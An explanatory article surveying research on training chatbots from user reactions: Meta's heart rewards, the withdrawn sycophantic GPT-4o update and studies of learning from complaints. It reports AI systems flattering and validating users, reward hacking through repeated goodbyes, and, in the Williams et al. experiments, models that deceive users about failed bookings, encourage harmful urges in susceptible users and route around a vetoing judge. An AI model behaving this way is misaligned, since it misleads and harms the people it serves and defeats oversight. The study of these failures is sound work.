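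The paper describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. The differences in the helpfulness reward model's scores imply that raters would prefer the version without hearts about 52% of the time over the one with weight 0.1, and 56% of the time over the one with weight 0.3. This loss is modest but grows with the weight on hearts. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights. Han and colleagues considered 0.1 the better compromise.

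Refusals cause part of the tension with safety. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, even if it was right to decline, so P[Love] sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. The team tried using a safety classifier to filter such cases out of the training data, but this hardly helped, so it left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Other kinds of unwelcome answer have no such safeguard unless the developer builds a reward for them. An example might be telling a tenant who hopes to leave in a month that she must wait two months.

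The oddest result was that the trained models began to sign off with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every message. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the model replied with a warm goodbye each time. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. This is reward hacking, since goodbyes accompanied users' approval in the training data but did not cause it. The team suggests counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

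Repeated goodbyes are at least easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied a more serious risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, and warn that this creates an incentive to manipulate or deceive the users most vulnerable to it.

Most of the change at Meta was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Warmth may well be part of a good answer in these settings, so some of the increase probably reflects a real improvement for those users.

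### Four biases in user reactions

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions to an AI character's message: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up and continuation models mostly agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices of the better version. The team still decided against using reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

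Users often react late in a conversation. If a tenant asks how much notice she must give, a good assistant might first ask to see the lease. She is unlikely to give that question a thumbs-up, but she may give one to the answer that follows. A model trained on her clicks learns to favor long, concrete answers over clarifying questions, even when it would have to guess.

Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. This pattern produced Meta AI's goodbyes. Nie and colleagues connect it with sycophancy in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained partly on thumbs ratings.

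Another problem is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose both get the same number of ratings, and 90% are positive for role-play but only 60% for images. A model that predicts reactions from the activity alone would have an AUROC of 0.70, which looks fairly good, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same request. Differences between topics may similarly explain some of P[Love]'s AUROC of 0.85, given how unevenly hearts are spread across them.

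Finally, the user's mood carries over from earlier turns. The reward models gave too much weight to whether she already sounded satisfied, compared with the latest answer. If she had been delighted with a letter the chatbot drafted, a later wrong answer about a notice period might still get a high score.

Removing a bias from the reward doesn't always remove it from the chatbot, because a language model also imitates the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, the team deleted all emojis before the reward model scored the answers. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

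### The failure of version 12

A failed update was another reason for the team's caution. Nie and colleagues first used a reward model to compare each new version of the character model's answers with those of the previous version, calculating one win rate for conversations with the public and another for internal conversations with testers and specialists. They then ran a week-long A/B test to measure breadth, or how regularly people engaged with the characters, and depth, or how much those who used them engaged.

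| Version | Win rate, public conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 was the biggest improvement of the six according to the reward model's scores on public conversations. But breadth did not measurably change, and depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%). The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

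That reward model learned from trained annotators' choices, not from users' hearts or thumbs. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason to limit the role of user reactions, but don't explain whether or how reactions were used to train it. The failure is better evidence against optimising any learned reward too hard than against using user reactions.

The team now tries to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Its results only partly support this limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on public conversations and were among the most successful. A large gap between the public and internal win rates looks like a better warning sign. Version 12 was the only one of the six that won most of the public comparisons but lost most of the internal ones.

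User reactions kept a smaller role in a method called rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, the developer scores them, and the best one becomes an example for the next model to imitate if its score is high enough. The ranking still relied mainly on the annotator-trained reward model, with additional scores from the thumbs-up and continuation models. Hearts were not used. A flawed score does less harm here than in reinforcement learning, because it only helps to choose among a few answers that a model has already written.

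The choice of reaction also matters. Training on hearts led Meta AI to end conversations, whereas rewarding it for continuing them would favour the opposite. Neither signal is a good guide to whether the tenant got the right answer. She may leave after the chatbot correctly tells her two months, but if it says one month and she notices clause 14, she has to continue the conversation to correct it.

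### Liking an answer and getting it right

Meta's A/B tests measured hearts and engagement but did not measure accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model, P[Love], was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. People did leave hearts on factual answers they believed to be correct, but this was not enough for the model to learn the difference.

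The results for the AI characters also show that engagement can depend very little on accuracy. Versions 11 and 12 had almost identical scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (85.2% and 85.1%), and the same score on a mathematics test, but very different effects on engagement. Version 14 did worse than version 13 on a programming test (55.8% against 62.6%), yet brought the largest increase in breadth. This is unsurprising for a product that people use for entertainment and company, but a rise in engagement therefore isn't evidence of fewer errors.

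Users may approve of a conversation because it has misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to identify conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief with the AI's help, such as a conspiracy theory. Those conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, and these users often said in the conversation that they regretted it.

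The ratings covered whole conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. There is also some evidence that other training data can weaken this bias. When *Who's in Charge?* used one of Claude's standard reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers to artificial prompts, the share of answers that encouraged unhealthy reliance on the AI changed little.

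Thumbs-down ratings have the opposite problem, because people can dislike a correct answer. Nam and colleagues note that a developer may be frustrated by a correct reply that she doesn't understand and satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. The following example uses invented numbers to show what this does to the ratings. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 10,000 are wrong. Users notice half of the errors and are displeased. They are also displeased with 9,000 of the right answers, perhaps because the news was bad or the tone was irritating. If 2% of displeased users click thumbs-down, and nobody else does, the developer sees this:

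| Answers | Total | User displeased | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Right | 90,000 | 9,000 | 180 |
| All | 100,000 | 14,000 | 280 |

Of the 280 thumbs-down, 180 are on right answers. If the developer treated every thumbs-down as an error label, 64% of the labels would be wrong, and training on them would discourage more right answers than wrong ones. Only 1% of the errors got a thumbs-down. The absence of a thumbs-down is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is right, since 9.9% of the answers without one are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

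Persuading more people to click would reveal more errors but leave the proportions unchanged. If every displeased user clicked, the developer would receive 14,000 thumbs-down, and 9,000 of them would still be on correct answers. The 5,000 errors that users didn't notice would remain unflagged.

Thumbs-down ratings are still useful for deciding which answers to check. An answer with a thumbs-down is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 10% for an answer picked at random. If an expert charges $10 per review and recognises every error, reviewing the 280 flagged answers costs $2,800 and finds 100 errors, at $28 per error. Finding 100 errors among randomly chosen answers would take about 1,000 reviews and cost $100 per error.

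## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to all ChatGPT users. It withdrew the update within days because the model was noticeably more sycophantic, a more serious problem than the side effects Meta saw in its controlled test of training on hearts. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

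### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By OpenAI's own account, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

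By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. A system prompt is easy to change but affects answers less than further training does, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their article also reports nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update is unlikely to explain most of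 them, since it was live for less than a week.

### How a thumbs reward can tip the balance

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

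OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Neither account mentions training the same update again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models, which would be the most direct test.

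An example with invented scores shows how the mechanism could work. Suppose our tenant has written an angry letter to her landlord and asks whether it is ready to send. The honest answer is that the letter demands something her lease doesn't allow. The flattering answer is that the letter is powerful and she should send it today. The primary reward gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a share w of the total weight, then

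reward for the honest answer = 1.0(1 − w) + 0.4w = 1 − 0.6w

reward for the flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6 + 0.3w is greater than 1 − 0.6w, or when w exceeds 4/9 (about 44%). The general threshold is a/(a + b), where a is the honest answer's advantage on the primary reward and b is the flattering answer's advantage on user ratings. If b doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the threshold would fall to 29%. A developer therefore needs to know how far apart the answers score on each signal to tell whether a weight is safe.

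Flattery becomes more common well before the tipping point. Suppose the model initially gives the two answers equally often, and the KL penalty, which keeps it close to its starting point, has a strength of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(difference in reward / 0.1), with these results:

| Weight on user ratings | Reward, honest answer | Reward, flattering answer | Flattering answers after training | Average user rating |
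|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 62% | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% | 0.80 |

The table also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a developer tests three changes that each move 20 percentage points of weight from the primary reward to signals that, like users, reward flattery. With any one of these changes, the model flatters the tenant 10% of the time, which the developer might miss or accept, but all three together raise that to 80%. This only illustrates how such an interaction could arise, because OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, and memory and fresher data may have affected the model in other ways.

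### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, with generally good results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than ordinary requests, such as asking for an opinion on a letter. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

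The update did well in A/B testing. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tried them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In our example, a test like this could not have detected the problem. The average user rating rises with every increase in the weight on user ratings, from 0.41 to 0.80, while the model gets worse at telling the tenant the truth. A bigger A/B test would only have measured that rise more precisely, because the same systematic error affects both the training signal and the test.

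The only warning came from people. OpenAI says some of the staff experts who tried the update in a "vibe check" felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

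A few experts had subjective doubts about the update, but the results from OpenAI's tests and users were positive. OpenAI released it and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test didn't measure what the experts were looking at, so users' approval was not evidence against their objection. The decision is easier to understand given that experts can also be wrong about taste, and that A/B tests are meant to stop a company from relying on its employees' preferences.

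User feedback also helped expose the fault. Over the weekend after the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, while people complained publicly about unearned praise. Written complaints can identify flattery as the problem, unlike counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What OpenAI has changed since

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

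In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without describing the change. OpenAI was also working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasoned that people come back to a product that helps them. But HH had done well on daily return visits, so that measure would not have revealed the problem.

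OpenAI published more detail about the training of GPT-5, released the same month. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. In our example, user ratings with half the weight put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. A sycophancy penalty of 0.1 would put the honest answer ahead by the same amount, without removing the user ratings.

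On a fixed set of conversations designed to resemble real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI doesn't explain in the GPT-5 system card how far the score used in training differed from the ones used in testing. If they were similar, the model may partly have learned to avoid answers the scorer would mark as sycophantic. The results from real traffic are more convincing than those from the fixed set, but OpenAI called them preliminary and gave no absolute rates.

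OpenAI then extended its tests to related risks. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for users in distress. Its safety review for GPT-5.1, released in November, added tests for mental health and emotional reliance. By May 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included mental health tests that use simulated users to follow a conversation as it develops.

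GPT-4o remained available to some users until February 2026. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). OpenAI has since required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use it widely as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident and because of the model's hacking ability, so they aren't evidence that the company solved the problem with user ratings.

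### Do users reward agreement?

The explanation depends on users giving higher ratings to answers that agree with or flatter them. The A/B test of HH is evidence that real users do this, at least when they see the answers one at a time or side by side. The test doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because OpenAI's engineers had also been trying to improve science, coding, intuition and memory, and users may have liked those changes.

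The reaction to GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. Some users found the less validating model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in an announcement linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year-end. Again, the two models differed in many ways, and competitors were improving at the same time.

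Two possible explanations could reconcile the public backlash against HH with this evidence. People may enjoy a compliment at first but stop believing the praise when every idea receives it. A thumbs-up records the first reaction, and a developer needs feedback over weeks to see the second. The people who complained may also have been atypical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and a version that most users mildly prefer can still infuriate a minority.

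A better experiment would give users two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether the model goes along with a mistake. It would also need cases where the user is right and the model should agree. If the tenant's letter is ready to send, a thumbs-up for telling her so is a good label. Ratings train a model to be sycophantic when they reward agreement regardless of whether the user is right, and a total count of thumbs-up can't distinguish those ratings from good labels.

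### Harm aimed at the most susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this problem five months before the GPT-4o update. Their 2024 experiment used only simulated users and models that are now old and small, but it still shows what training on ratings can do when only a few users reward bad answers.

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

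| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
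| Politics | A user reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and a second language model rated its answers from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. Williams and colleagues labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these labels with KTO, which learns from yes/no labels, and repeated the process with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

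At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for failed bookings, because no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would welcome a difficult truth. The team therefore split the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges and had background notes hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other group rewarded good advice and had notes suggesting independence.

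When only 2% of users belonged to the susceptible group, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful urges and behaved properly with nearly everyone else, because the total reward is highest when each group gets the answers it likes. The share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage, if the model can tell the groups apart. They also found that the notes didn't have to describe anyone as gullible, as long as the two groups differed in some way.

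A widely used chatbot could supply many such examples even if the trait were much rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to target these users or that they would reward harmful answers.

Average scores can hide this kind of harm. If a model mistreats only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain about two bad ones. Standard tests may produce none, because their prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

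Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose its behaviour either. When the team asked the trained therapy model to reason before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, according to the background notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

### Safety data and vetoes

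The team's first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the therapy model's scores on the public sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The team also tried to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, served as an outside judge and could veto any conversation regardless of the user's rating. In different versions, it followed a general instruction to look for harm, applied a list of written principles, or scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. Another version used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case, and combining the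 last two did not add their benefits together.

They failed for two different reasons. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations. By the end of therapy training, it was vetoing nearly all of them, but the model still became more harmful. Williams and colleagues think the model learned from the conversations that passed. Among acceptable answers, users rated the slightly more encouraging ones slightly higher, and the model became more encouraging than any example it had seen in training. If they are right, removing the worst examples isn't enough, because the remaining ratings still reward more encouraging answers.

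In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to detect the harm. It flagged false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model stopped making them and learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let the conversation through, although the user never found out that the booking had failed. Human reviewers with access to the booking records might have noticed the failure, but the team didn't test this, and people can also approve work that only looks right.

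Paid raters are harder to manipulate than users in one respect. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal their own weaknesses in the conversation, and a chatbot with memory can also use what they revealed in earlier ones.

OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would help when the harm becomes obvious over time. The tenant, for example, may think less of the flattering answer once her landlord replies to the letter. The plan would help less with a user who comes to depend on the chatbot's approval and stays satisfied for months. Some researchers expect a model trained for long-term approval to have more opportunity to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

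## Learning from what users write and do after an answer

Users also give feedback in what they type after an answer, but researchers disagree about whether training on replies such as "No, look at clause 14" improves a model.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for them in two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many people are testing the chatbots. The team sorted users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of negative feedback:

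- rewording the request;
- pointing out an error and correcting it ("two months, not one");
- pointing out an error without correcting it ("that's wrong");
- asking for information that the answer left out.

Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations in full and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages, though little of it was praise. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found far less feedback in 10,000 WildChat follow-ups: 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues classified the messages with a language model, whereas Liu and colleagues labelled their small sample by hand. Some messages are also ambiguous, since a request for more detail can count as a complaint or as the next step in a conversation.

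Praise was a poor indicator of answer quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and Liu and colleagues noticed that users tended to praise a model for complying with an improper request. Many of the praised answers in the LMSYS data came from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its safety rules and encourages it when it does. Training a model to produce answers that users praise would reinforce those answers too, so the team concentrated on complaints.

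### Training on complaints

To turn complaints into training examples, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the original requests. It wrote one set from the request alone and another from the request, the old answer and the user's complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these answers at a time. For comparison, they trained the models on new answers to random requests. They also tried KTO, which used only whether each original answer had drawn praise or a complaint.

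GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher scores are better:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
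| Old answers, marked as praised or criticised (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which needs no user feedback. Reading the complaints produced the best results on MT-Bench but did worse than ignoring them on WildBench. With training on the LMSYS chats, reading the complaints again did worse on WildBench, and results on MT-Bench were mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

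Some of the noise probably came from how the complaints were found. GPT-4o-mini also did this job, and in the conversations that the team had fully labelled, only 30% of the messages it classed as negative were actually negative. If it was equally inaccurate on the training data, most of the "complaints" behind the last two rows of the table were not complaints. The experiment is good evidence against training on replies picked out by a weak model, but it is weaker evidence about what accurately identified complaints could do.

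The team also used a reward model to compare the two sets of new answers directly. Given only the original request, the reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint in 9% of WildChat cases and 19% of LMSYS cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 44% and 48%. Without the user's second message, the reward model tended to score the answer that met the request in that message lower than the other answer.

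### Repairing deliberate errors

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges were the reason feedback had looked useless. To test this, they needed answers whose errors they knew, so they made some:

1. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model.
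2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash corrupted each answer in four ways while changing as little as possible. It swapped a cause with its effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts from a database lost its condition and would delete every account.
3. The same model wrote a short, casual complaint of the kind a user might type.
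4. A language model revised the corrupted answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it.
5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read a complaint that contained the correct fix and decided whether each revision had made the repair.

When annotators checked 64 of the corrupted answers, they agreed that 92% were now wrong. The team also ran the last two steps on 1,000 real complaints from public chats. Gemini 3 Flash served as the large model and Qwen3-8B as the small one:

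| Errors and model | Repaired without the complaint | Repaired with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberate errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the small model on deliberate errors, 49.2% and 80.8%, a gain of 32 points instead of 35. Either way, the complaints helped a great deal. Even for the large model, which could repair most of the errors without them, they cut the share left unrepaired from 13.7% to 4.4%.

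More specific complaints helped more. In a smaller test with deliberate errors, a bare "wrong" raised the large model's repair rate by 3.4 points and the small model's by 10.3. Naming the problem raised the rates by 6.3 and 16.7 points. The full correction had raised them by 9.3 and about 32 points. A typed correction therefore helped about three times as much as a bare "wrong", which contains roughly the same information as a thumbs-down.

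### The judge that chose the wrong answer

The team then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. On real conversations with the large model, Gemini chose the revision made without the complaint 55% of the time and the one made with it 32.5% of the time. The rest were ties.

That could be a reasonable choice when both revisions fix the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint passed the repair check and the other one failed. On real conversations, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. On deliberate errors, the rates were 54.6% and 80.8%.

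The judge could recognise the deliberate errors in an easier comparison. It chose o3's original answer over the corrupted but otherwise nearly identical version at least 96% of the time. Two full revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without a complaint contained more changes of style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favoured these revisions because they were more polished.

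They also found that models tend to miss the same errors when judging as when editing. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of the small model's revisions, only one of which was correct. It chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it could repair the error by itself, and 72% of the time when it had needed the user's complaint. Users' complaints therefore help most with the errors that an AI judge is most likely to miss.

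The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the 34% figure suggests, because it depends on the repair check. The check agreed well with human annotators on deliberate errors (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). A real user who writes "that's wrong" hasn't said what would be right, so the check can only estimate whether the revision addressed the complaint. This favors a model that has read the complaint, even if the complaint was mistaken.

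The judge's choices also give some reason to doubt the check. For the large model, the judge preferred the revision made with the complaint in 32.5% of all real cases and in 34.0% of those where, according to the check, only that revision fixed the problem. Either the judge missed the repairs, or the check often counted problems as fixed when they weren't. For deliberate errors, where the check was reliable, limiting the comparison to such cases raised the figure from 27% to 55%. The 55% is therefore the safer estimate of how the judge performs on errors that a strong model can't fix unaided, though it is still a poor score when only one of the two answers is right.

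### From one answer to the next user's answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training but did not train a model. Revising an answer is easier than getting a new one right after training, because the complaint is in the model's input. A trained model has to get the next tenant's lease right before anybody complains, so it must have learned something more general than "two months".

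Much real feedback does not apply to every user. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but a model that learned from it would give everyone vegan pasta. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to all users who might ask the same question, and the team dropped the rest before measuring repair rates. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the model's classifications.

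In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had language models break real feedback into separate points and sort them more strictly. Only 18–19% of the points were requirements that every valid answer must meet, such as giving the right notice period. Another 43–44% were refinements that suit some users, such as putting the answer in a table. The remaining 38% gave no reliable direction, for example because the user had moved on to a new request. The data already excluded neutral replies, so the share of useful points in raw chats is presumably even lower.

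Li and colleagues also found that feedback was relevant, specific and detailed enough to act on for 50.4% of tasks with real users but 97.0% of tasks with simulated users. So experiments in which a language model writes the complaints, including the one with deliberate errors, probably make learning from users look easier than it is.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' reply offers a good explanation for Liu and colleagues' reward-model comparison, in which the verdicts changed greatly once the reward model saw the complaint. But even then, the answers written with the complaint won slightly less than half the time, so removing the bias didn't reveal a benefit. The reply explains less about the benchmark results, because GPT-4 graded every model on the same new questions, with no hidden complaints to overlook. A judge that favours polished answers might still have graded some models unfairly, but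 nobody has tested this. Both teams can be right, because a complaint usually helps to repair the answer it is about, while training on thousands of unsorted complaints can make a model worse at other requests.

### Sorting the replies before training

Peng and colleagues sorted user replies more carefully and trained a reward model on them. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to place each WildChat reply on a five-level scale from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. Replies with weak evidence went into the neutral middle category. The researchers discarded most of these but counted some as positive if they came within two turns of praise on the same topic. This left 186,000 answers with grades from 1 to 4.

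The reward model estimates the chance that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these up:

score = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

With chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the expected grade, so developers can compare scores across prompts, which they can't do with Bradley–Terry scores.

A few hundred labels that all err in the same direction can determine how a reward model treats a whole class of requests. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such complaints and correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final number. In tests where a refusal was the right answer, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with this correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, where the model should have preferred the helpful answer, the correction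 lowered its accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

On a benchmark of correctness, Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 65.6%, compared with 60.6–64.4% for eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger. It did less well on another standard test, scoring 86.0% against a best score of 95.1%. The correctness result is encouraging, given that heart reactions at Meta gave a reward model very little information about facts. Users often mention errors in written replies, which they can't do with a heart reaction.

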